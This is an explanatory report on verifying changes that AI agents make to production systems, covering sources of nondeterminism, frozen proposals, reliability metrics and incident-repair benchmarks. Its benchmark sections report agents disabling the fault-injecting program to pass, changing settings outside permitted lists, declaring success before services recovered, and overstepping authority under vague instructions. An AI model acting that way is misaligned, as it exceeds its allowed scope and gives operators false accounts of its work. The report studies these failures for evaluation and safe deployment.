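# How to verify changes that AI agents make to production systems

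## Variable agents and systems that need repeatable behaviour

AI agents are language models that run in a loop, planning a step, calling a tool, reading the result and acting again. Companies now let agents edit the code, configuration, data and infrastructure of production systems, the live systems that users or other systems depend on. Verifying these changes means checking whether each one does what someone asked for and affects nothing else.

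Changes made by agents are harder to verify than those made by ordinary software, because an agent may answer the same request with two different edits, while operators want tools that behave the same way every time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that much of this variation starts when the model chooses its next fragment of text partly at random. The agent's loop then enlarges the variation, so a difference that may only rephrase a sentence in a chatbot may produce a different database query in an agent.

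### Changes that agents make

Some of this work is code maintenance. Engineers at the financial data company Bloomberg used language models to move repositories (stores of a program's code and its history) from older build and packaging tools to newer ones. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,333 pull requests, which are proposed edits that a repository's owners can accept or refuse. When the count closed, at least two months after each request opened, the owners had merged 729 and made no decision on most of the others.

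Cloud infrastructure is also defined largely in text files. Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster of machines, reads files called manifests, which contain settings such as how many copies of each service should run. An agent investigating an incident might conclude that a service named api-gateway needs five copies. That would require changing one number in one manifest. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) studies how to make such an edit without damaging the rest of the file.

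The evidence on networks comes mostly from laboratories. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents a plain-language goal and a set of emulated routers. The agents read the existing configurations, issued commands to several devices, ran diagnostics such as ping, and submitted the result for testing. The researchers say that few operators would let an agent configure a production network directly.

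The change an agent makes may be a repaired data table. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) describes a case in which a data pipeline fails and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent writes only to a branch, a separate version of the data that leaves production untouched. A program checks the branch against the engineer's criteria, and the engineer then decides whether to merge it. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying storage system from the company Bauplan, which has run millions of jobs on hundreds of thousands of these branches.

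### One firewall request, three answers

Suppose that a reporting service needs to read a company's orders database. The service runs on the subnet 10.20.4.0/24, a block of 256 network addresses that share their first 24 bits. The database has the address 10.30.1.10 and listens on port 5432. Between them stand 40 firewalls, which deny all other access to the database. An engineer asks an agent to let the reporting service through, and three runs of the same agent produce three rules:

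```
A   permit tcp  10.20.4.0/24  ->  10.30.1.10  port 5432
    deny   all

B   permit tcp  10.20.0.0/16  ->  10.30.1.10  port 5432
    deny   all

C   deny   all
    permit tcp  10.20.4.0/24  ->  10.30.1.10  port 5432
```

A firewall would accept all three versions. Version A permits exactly the subnet in the request, which has 256 addresses. Version B permits all 65,536 addresses that start with 10.20. The reporting service works under B, but 65,280 addresses that have no reason to reach the orders database could also connect to it.

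Version C contains the same permit line as A, but the line has no effect. A firewall checks its list from the top and applies the first rule that matches a packet. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the rule that handles an input as the leftmost matching rule in the list, with an implicit deny at the end. In C, the deny rule matches every packet, so none reaches the permit line below it.

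Order matters in practice because real access lists often contain conflicting rules. Mondal and colleagues examined 11,088 access lists on a university campus and found that 37.7% contained at least two rules that would treat the same packet differently. Many of these conflicts are harmless, such as the narrow permit above a blanket deny in version A. About 18.6% of the lists contained conflicts in which neither rule's scope lies entirely within the other's.

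The number of firewalls also matters. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) explains that a deny rule works if it sits at one point on each path the traffic could take, whereas a permit rule must be present at every point on all of them. If the reporting traffic could cross any of the 40 firewalls, the change has to reach all 40, and missing one can cut off the service whenever traffic crosses that firewall.

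### What operators mean by deterministic

An environment is deterministic when the same input and starting state always give the same result. Davineni states that, for configuration edits, the same intent and the same repository must produce the same diff (a list of the differences between two versions of a file).

An operator can test a deterministic change on a copy of the system and expect the same result on the original. An auditor can rerun last month's configuration files to see how the system reached its present state. Operators can often undo a change by applying the previous version of the files, provided that nothing irreversible has happened since. Many teams rely on this repeatability in a practice called GitOps. They keep the intended configuration in the version-control system Git, people review each edit there, and software updates the live system to match the repository.

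Operators also want changes to be idempotent. CNCF's *Idempotence*, an entry in the glossary of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, defines an idempotent operation as one that leads to the same outcome however many times someone executes it. If apply(c, s) stands for the state that results from applying change c to state s, the condition is

apply(c, apply(c, s)) = apply(c, s).

An instruction is idempotent if running it twice leaves the system in the same state as running it once. "Set the number of copies to five" is idempotent, but "add two copies" is not, even though it is deterministic. The difference matters when a change fails partway. If the connection drops while software is updating the 23rd firewall, nobody knows whether that device took the new rule. If the instruction is "make sure this rule is present, once, above the deny rule", the software can start again from the first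 firewall. If it is "insert this rule", a second attempt leaves duplicates on some devices. Traffic still flows as intended with two copies, but an engineer who later removes one will wrongly believe that access has ended.

Instructions of the "make sure" kind rely on a distinction between desired state, which is what the configuration specifies, and actual state, which is what the system is. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares the two to a thermostat. The dial setting is the desired state, the room temperature is the actual state, and the thermostat switches the heating on or off to bring them together. *RFC 8342* (Bjorklund and colleagues, 2018), the internet standard on the subject, makes the same distinction for network equipment, separating the value that a user configured from the value that the device is using. The two can differ because of the hardware, other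 devices, or simply the time a new setting takes to spread. Operators call a gap that opens between desired and actual state "drift".

The blast radius of a change is the number of users, machines or records it can affect if it is faulty. It depends on what the change contains and how someone applies it. A faulty list on one firewall disturbs the traffic through that device, while the same list applied to all 40 firewalls at once could stop all traffic through them.

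Production systems are only partly deterministic. Machines slow down under load, messages arrive in a different order, and other people and programs make changes at the same time. A Kubernetes cluster may never reach a stable state, which the Kubernetes documentation treats as acceptable so long as the controlling software keeps making useful corrections. Concurrent changes are more dangerous than the other disturbances, and a race between two automated processes lay behind the large Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025. Terraform, a widely used tool that builds cloud infrastructure from text files, holds a lock while it works to guard against concurrent changes. HashiCorp's manual page *terraform apply command* warns that disabling the lock is dangerous when others might run commands against the same system. The starting state can therefore change even when the input stays fixed, and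 an agent adds a second source of variation.

### Repeatable and correct

An agent's variation is only part of the problem, because an agent that gives the same answer every time can still be unsafe. One that produced version B on every run, for example, would expose the database every time.

In Davineni's experiment, the less accurate model was the more consistent one. Two models each had five tries at 83 small edits to Kubernetes manifests, and on each try the model rewrote the whole file. The smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got two of the edits right on all five tries and the other 81 wrong on all five, because it kept altering unrelated parts of the file. The stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, was right in 97.6% of its attempts, but on six of the edits it succeeded on some tries and damaged the file on others. About 80 of the edits fall within a single file, so the exact rates may not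 carry over to other repositories, and Davineni treats the six inconsistent edits as indicative only, but the contrast between the two models is too large to depend on these limitations.

Repeatable behaviour is still some evidence that an agent is right. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching through documents. When a model took only one or two distinct sequences of actions over its ten runs, it was right 82 to 87% of the time; when it took four or more, it was right 41 to 65% of the time. But on 5.5 to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, it behaved consistently and answered wrongly. Such cases made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models, and 25% of those of Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent. Some of these errors were right answers in a form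 that the automatic scoring missed. Answering questions is also quite different from editing firewalls, and these models are no longer the newest. Even so, the result suggests that as agents become more consistent, comparing repeated runs will miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

Variation can also be harmless. Liu and colleagues point out that a network task has no single right solution, since many command sequences lead to the same network behaviour. Two runs that both produce version A may attach different comments to the rule, which does not affect how the network handles packets. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied a good deal in the arguments they passed to them, and that the varying arguments did not predict failure. That finding is an average over many tasks, so it is not a safe guide to any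 particular argument. Versions A and B differ in one argument, the address range. Hydari and Iqbal give a similar example, in which a database query that selects customers with the status "active" differs materially from one that selects "active" or "pending", although the text is nearly the same.

The important property is therefore accuracy, meaning that a change does what was asked and nothing else. It is much harder to test that a change does nothing else. A trial connection from the reporting service to the database would fail under version C and expose the fault at once, but it would succeed under both A and B. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their benchmark, where the tests check for unwanted behaviour only if the instruction expressly forbids it. A configuration could therefore pass every test and still break a connection that the instruction didn't mention.

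### Freezing the proposal

In most of the systems described above, the agent's behaviour can vary freely while it works out a proposal. The proposal then becomes a fixed file, which ordinary software checks and applies without calling the model again.

In Davineni's tool for Kubernetes, the agent supplies a short record that names the resource, the field and the new value, and gives a reason for the change. Conventional code finds the resource in the repository, locates the characters that hold the old value, and replaces only those. If the target is missing, or if several candidates fit and the code cannot settle on one, it rejects the request. Otherwise it shows the resulting diff and opens a pull request, which only a person can merge. This procedure made the intended edit in all 415 test runs, but the test supplied the correct field and value in advance. The result therefore shows that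 the code applies a known change faithfully. Davineni leaves it to human reviewers to decide whether the change is the right one.

Bloomberg divided the work in a similar way. In one of the two migrations, the model only extracted facts from the old build files into a structured record, and fixed templates generated the new files from that record. Corchero and colleagues had earlier used a model to sort packages into categories, but stopped partly because it could put the same package in different categories on different runs. Their working rule was to expand the model's role in generating changes but not in verifying them. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026), a report on software that connects business systems, describes a stricter procedure. Each later edit by the model is applied to a copy of the last accepted version, both versions go through the same deterministic checks, and the edit is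 kept only if no measure gets worse.

Terraform users have the same choice, with or without an agent. Terraform can save its plan, the list of proposed actions, to a file. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, applying that file performs only the listed changes, even if planning and applying happen on different machines at different times. Without a saved file, the apply command creates a new plan when it runs. An agent that regenerates its rule when applying it creates the same problem in a worse form. The firewalls may then receive a different rule from the one the reviewer approved.

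The design also divides permissions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, separates the authority to propose changes from the authority to execute them, so an agent may draft a diff that it cannot apply. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) uses the term governed execution for the controlled path from an approved proposal to an operational change, including the monitoring and record-keeping afterwards. There is little evidence for the full path. Of the 13 operational systems that the survey found, eight only read from the systems they served and five could propose or carry out limited changes. None had been evaluated from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback, the return to an earlier known-good version.

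For the firewall request, freezing means that the engineer, the checking software and all 40 devices use the same file, and that the previous rule list remains available to restore. The file can still be wrong. If the agent's one proposal happens to be version B, the software will install B on every firewall. The network can also change between approval and application. A colleague who inserts a broad deny rule above the proposed line during that time can turn version A into version C without changing the file.

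## Why the same request produces different changes

Freezing a proposal ensures that every firewall receives the same rule, even though three runs of one agent proposed three different rules. According to Hydari and Iqbal, variation can enter at every step of the agent's loop: when the agent's program assembles the context (all the text the model receives), when the model generates output, when the program parses that output into an action, and when a tool carries out the action in the live environment.

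### Token sampling

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The decoder, the software that selects the next token, converts these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. The decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Raising the temperature makes it more likely to draw a lower-scoring token.

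Suppose that an agent is writing the tool call that adds the firewall rule, and has got as far as "10.20." in the source address. If the next token is "4", the call will permit 10.20.4.0/24, which is version A. If it is "0", the call will permit 10.20.0.0/16, which is version B. The model gives "4" a score of 24.625 and "0" a score of 24.5, and all other tokens score far lower. The probabilities are then:

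| Temperature | "4" (version A) | "0" (version B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 22% |

Even at a temperature of 0.1, more than one run in five would open the database to the whole /16. Lowering the temperature reduces variation more when one token scores clearly higher than the others. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-support agent, the token for looking up an order scores 1.15 points more than the token for escalating the case. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the lookup token's probability from 64% to 87%.

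Decoders draw using pseudorandom numbers, which come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. At temperature 1, if the algorithm returns 0.50, the decoder selects "4", because "4" is assigned the first 53% of the range from 0 to 1. A second run with the same seed returns 0.50 again, and the decoder selects "4" again if the scores are the same.

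At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so most software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. If the scores were the same on every run, the agent in the example would always write version A.

### Model serving

In practice the scores vary slightly from run to run, because computers round when they add. Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme case in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

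The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together, in a batch, to make full use of its graphics processors (GPUs). The low-level GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for small and large batches. When there are few requests, for example, a kernel may divide one long sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. A request's scores therefore depend on how busy the server is. The same batch would normally give the same result, but users cannot see or control who else is sending requests. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever in the batch the request sits.

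These rounding differences usually have no effect, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. In the firewall example, a single rounding step would lower the score of "4" from 24.625 to 24.5, tying it with "0". Greedy decoders commonly break a tie by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which could well be the "0" of version B.

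Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

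Answers can vary even when the batch size stays the same. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller model with a single request in the batch and still got different answers to the same prompt. In one comparison, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which reversed the ranking of two tokens and changed the rest of the text. The variation stopped when the researchers disabled one of the GPU maker's default routines. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of GPUs can also alter greedy output, and reasoning models are especially sensitive because an early rounding difference can redirect a long chain of thought.

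The wording of a model's output changes far more often than its substance. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding. The text of the solution changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Qi and colleagues ran a test closer to an agent's work, using 188 requests that called for a function call. The composition of the batch changed the call in two of them, or about 1%, though the sample was small. If that rate held generally, about a fifth of agent runs with 20 tool calls would contain at least one call that could change with the server's load.

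### Context, parsing and the live environment

The same request can reach the model with different context. Before each call to the model, the agent's program combines the request with standing instructions, a list of tools, the conversation so far, and any documents it has retrieved. One run might retrieve an inventory that lists the reporting service under 10.20.4.0/24, while another retrieves an old network plan that assigns all of 10.20.0.0/16 to reporting. Version B would be a sensible answer given the old plan, and a lower temperature would only make the agent more likely to give it.

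Next, a parser turns the model's text into an action. If the text is malformed, the program may reject it and ask the model again, with the error message added to the context. A missing bracket can therefore lead to a second attempt that differs in content as well as in form. Time limits have a similar effect. If a firewall takes 31 seconds to reply and the limit is 30, the agent may follow a fallback path it doesn't reach in other runs.

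The live environment also affects what the agent does next. Suppose the agent applies version A to a test network and tries to connect while the database is restarting. The connection fails, so the agent concludes that the rule is too narrow and widens it to version B. A minute later, the same test would have succeeded and the agent would have stopped at version A. No seed or temperature setting can prevent this, because the model received different information in the two runs.

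### The cost of deterministic serving

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot split each sum in the way that is fastest for the current batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in normal mode and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on the lab's work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting overhead at about 34%.

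*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss: SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by 24 to 36% when all the requests were available at the start. The loss can be greater when only some requests need deterministic answers, because every request in a batch goes through the same kernels. With 11 ordinary requests, the server generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the rate for the whole batch fell by 56%, to about 415.

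Their remedy is to generate tokens with the normal fast kernels and check them afterwards. At intervals, the server replays a fixed number of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, so the sums always run in the same order. It keeps the tokens that match, corrects the first mismatch and regenerates everything after it. The user sees only checked tokens. Requests that do not ask for determinism skip the check, and in the test with 11 requests the server still generated 911 tokens per second.

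By November 2026 researchers had reduced the slowdown further. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary when the serving program chooses among them by batch size. Their system fixes these choices in advance. Averaged over each workload, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. Qi and colleagues pad requests to a fixed length so that the batch's shape never changes, which added 5 to 7% to vLLM's running time. Both methods guarantee identical output only while the model, hardware, software and settings stay the same.

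New kernels can bring the problem back. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of GPU code written by AI agents, found 19 violations of batch invariance among 83 released programs.

### What operators can get in late 2026

An operator who runs an open model can make its output deterministic by accepting slower inference. vLLM has a mode for this that can be turned on with one setting, and it works with a seed at ordinary temperatures as well as with greedy decoding. According to the vLLM manual page *Batch Invariance*, the mode was still in beta in late November 2026, and the developers had validated it on a listed set of models. SGLang has its own version, but Xin and colleagues found that its seeded output changed whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

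Customers who reach a model through a commercial service have less control. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but promised only its "best effort" to return the same result. Each response carried a fingerprint that changed when the company updated the model or its infrastructure, and OpenAI expected output to be "mostly" identical if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. Microsoft, which offers the same feature, warns that some variation is common even then and that longer responses vary more. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that the company has marked it as deprecated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. OpenAI's current reference page confirms only that available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Anyone who builds an agent on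 a hosted model should therefore expect some variation that no setting removes.

### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it removes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | The random draw | Scores, context, tool results |
| Fixed seed | Differences between random draws | Scores, context, tool results |
| Batch-invariant serving | The effect of other users' requests | Model, hardware and software versions |
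| Pinned model version | Unannounced changes of model | Serving hardware and software |
| Frozen context | Differences in documents, memory and instructions | Sampling and serving |
| Recorded tool outputs | Changes in the live system during a replay | Sampling and serving |

No single row is enough to make an agent's run repeatable. For example, a seed reproduces the draw of 0.50, but the same draw may select a different token if the context has changed.

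Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the entire run: the context of each call, the model's output, the parsed action, the tool's result, and any validation failures and retries. An operator can then feed the recorded outputs back through the agent's program without calling the model. This works even for a hosted model, and it shows whether the parser or a validation rule caused a fault, but not how the model would respond to a corrected instruction.

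To find that out, the operator has to call the model again and supply the recorded tool outputs in place of live ones. The replay works only while the agent repeats its original actions. If the agent issues a new command, the log contains no result for it, and the operator needs a snapshot or simulation of the system to continue.

### Writing a script once

For a recurring task, the agent can write a script that people review and then run many times without the model. A script for the firewall request would take a source subnet, a destination, a port and a list of devices. On each device, it would look for the rule, insert it above the deny line if it was missing, and stop with an error if the rule list did not have the expected form. Unlike a saved plan, which fixes the actions for a single change, the script fixes the procedure for every change of the same kind.

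This removes the first four sources of variation from every later run, since there is no sampling, serving, context or parsing of model output. The live environment can still change, so the script must check each device's state before it acts. Reviewers also have to examine the logic only once, although someone still has to check its input values, such as the source subnet.

The method suits routine requests such as opening a port or renewing a certificate. It is much less useful for investigating an unfamiliar outage, where the agent has to choose each step based on the result of the last. A faulty script also repeats its fault on every run, so the one review has to be thorough.

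### The dispute over deterministic output

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that forcing a model to give the same answer every time is a mistake, because a language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and reducing it to one answer per prompt hides its uncertainty. The paper reports that models that appear perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often fail on reworded versions of it, and that rare dangerous outputs show up only with repeated sampling. At temperature zero, the firewall agent would write version A on every run, and the operator would never learn that version B was almost as likely. A small change in the wording of the request might be enough to make the agent write B.

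Gond and colleagues accept that variety is useful in creative work, but say that evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests (which check that an update has not broken something that used to work) require output that matches bit for bit. An investigator who asks why an agent chose version B has to reproduce that run, and a fresh sample might well produce version A. Joshi and colleagues agree that exact repeatability is very valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits, but they object to making it the default goal.

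The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Most of the harms that Joshi and colleagues describe come from taking a single greedy answer, and batch-invariant serving does not require greedy decoding. An operator could run the firewall agent with 20 different seeds at an ordinary temperature and count how often version B appears, which is the kind of evidence consistency scores summarise. If the context and tool outputs were recorded, the operator could also replay any of the 20 runs exactly. This is practical for operators who run their own models, but much less practical for customers of a hosted service.

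### Identical output can be identically wrong

Deterministic serving does not make answers more accurate. In the test by Xin and colleagues, the model solved between 93.7% and 94.0% of the 1,319 maths problems in SGLang's standard mode, where its answers changed with the load. In deterministic mode, it produced the same text at every load and solved 93.6%, giving the same wrong answers to the other 84 problems each time.

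## Measuring an agent's reliability before giving it write access

An error that an agent repeats on every run is easier to manage than one that appears only on some runs, because a single test can expose it. Most published scores don't show this difference, since they report only the share of tasks that an agent completed. Before letting an agent change live systems, an operator also needs to know whether it fails on the same tasks each time and what else it changes while working.

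### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Suppose an operator tests two agents on ten kinds of change request, running each request many times. The first agent succeeds 90% of the time on every kind. The second always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, perhaps because it mishandles IPv6 addresses. Both have an overall success rate of 90%.

Two measures of repeated attempts separate them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

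pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k suits work where someone can discard bad attempts, such as writing eight versions of a program and keeping one that passes its tests. A change to production usually has to be right the first time, so pass^k is closer to what an operator needs.

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate pass^k from n recorded runs of a task, of which c succeeded. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

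C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If four out of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks. Estimating pass^k requires at least k runs of each task, so five runs are too few to estimate pass^8.

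*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a third measure, outcome consistency, as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the observed success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| Measure | 90% on every kind of request | Always right on nine kinds, always wrong on one |
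|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | above 0.99 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The operator can find the second agent's weakness by testing each kind of request once against a known right answer, and can then send IPv6 requests to a person. The agent succeeds every time on the remaining requests. The operator can't do the same for the first agent, because its failures aren't confined to one kind of request.

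Until the operator makes that exclusion, though, the second agent is no safer than the first. Pass^k measures repeated success on the same task, but when eight requests are drawn at random from all ten kinds, each agent has a 43% chance of getting all eight right. A high consistency score isn't good in itself either, since an agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1.

### The Princeton study

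Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

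They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and scored the agents on four dimensions:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar amounts of computing.
- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when the researchers reword the request, inject faults into a fifth of the tool calls, or rename data fields and reformat dates.
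- **Predictability** compares the agent's confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after each task, with whether it succeeded.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how severe the consequences are. A language model judged this from the transcripts.

The overall reliability score averages the first three. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

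Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents handled tool faults well. Rewording the request caused more trouble, though the effect varied by model. This matters for an operator whose engineers phrase their tickets differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, as in Davineni's test of Kubernetes edits.

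The results on predictability show that sending a change to a person whenever the agent reports low confidence is a limited safeguard. In recent models, average confidence matches the average success rate more closely than in earlier models. On GAIA, however, confidence scores became no better at distinguishing the tasks a model failed from those it completed correctly.

In late November 2026, the latest models on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released by May, so Princeton does not appear to have tested the newest models yet. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Outcome consistency across the 15 agents ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistency, mostly because it kept failing the same tasks.

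The failures of more capable agents also tend to cluster on particular tasks. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 succeeded 60.3% of the time, with an outcome consistency of about 0.80. If its chance of success had been 60.3% on every task, its outcome consistency over five runs would have averaged about 0.23. GPT-5.2 is therefore much more like the second agent in the example than the first, and an operator who tested it on each kind of task could find many of its failures in advance.

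Older consistency figures from this study are too low. The formula in the preprint gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. Under the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36 on that task.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because only perfect accuracy guarantees consistency, and no current model is near that on realistic tasks. The main limitation of their study is its narrow testing. It used two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do and don't involve infrastructure, and only one agent program per benchmark. Running the models at temperature zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

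### Benchmarks in which agents repair running systems

Several benchmarks come closer to production work. They deploy an application on a Kubernetes cluster and introduce a fault, which an agent must find and repair. This work is known as site reliability engineering (SRE). The benchmarks differ most in what counts as a repair.

Early benchmarks for repair agents were easy to pass. AIOpsLab (2025) accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench (2025) accepts one if the alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a loop that restarts the software would pass eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. In both benchmarks, an agent could also find and switch off the program injecting the fault.

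SREGym hides that program from the agent, and checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy. Clark and colleagues ran each of its 90 problems three times per agent. The agents both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 27 to 61% of runs, though newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Depending on the agent, they also repaired 22 to 62% of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly. Some noticed that the fault persisted and tried again, while others applied a standard remedy that happened to work.

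None of these three benchmarks penalises collateral damage. An agent could open an unrelated port while fixing the fault and still get full marks.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that look after an application for 90 minutes while about 60 faults arrive, with around six active at any time. For each fault, agents earn equal credit for linking it to the right alerts, locating its cause, and repairing it before it disappears. Attempting a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, halves the score for the whole run. The benchmark also records actions outside the affected part of the system, but these do not lower the main score. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. An agent could reach 67 without repairing anything, and the agents tested almost never completed a repair in time. The researchers deliberately made the schedule harsher than a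 normal hour of operations, so the score is a better measure of how agents perform under pressure than of how they handle routine changes.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest test, with 20 tasks built on business applications. A repair has to pass two sets of checks. The first measures errors and delays for three minutes under continuing traffic. The second restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, confirms that protected data is intact, and fails any agent that made a change the task did not permit. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 59% of its runs on average and about 64% at its best setting. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%.

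Across all ten models, 1,948 of 3,000 runs failed. In 448 of them, or 15% of all runs, the agent had changed a setting outside the permitted list. The setting usually belonged to a different subsystem from the fault. In 57 cases the agent picked the right setting but moved it past its limit.

Many agents also failed after making the right change. Of the 1,638 runs in which the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, 672 still failed. In about half of these, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often because it kept making changes. In 38 runs, for example, the agent set a limit on database connections correctly, then raised it above its ceiling. A benchmark that stopped at the first sign of recovery would have passed many of these runs. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used 12 infrastructure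 tasks, also concludes that immediate recovery is an incomplete measure of what an agent can do.

Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test of repairs to live PostgreSQL databases, in which human administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. They also cite a study in which coding agents given vague operational instructions overstepped their authority in 56 to 68% of runs.

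These scores are too low to justify letting an agent repair incidents unsupervised, but they are a poor guide to how it will handle simpler work. Diagnosing an outage is much harder than editing a known field, which the stronger model in Davineni's test nearly always did correctly. To find out how often an agent will get firewall requests wrong, an operator has to test it on firewall requests.

### How many runs are enough

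Public benchmarks are mainly for comparing models, which takes far fewer runs than showing that a model is safe to use. For example, the evaluation organisation METR publishes models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is useful for tracking progress, but a 50% success rate is too low for an agent that changes production systems.

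An operator needs many runs to show that an agent rarely fails. If the agent fails with probability f on each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. An operator who sees 300 such runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

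| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at 50 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about three a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | one every two days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about one a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | one every 20 days |

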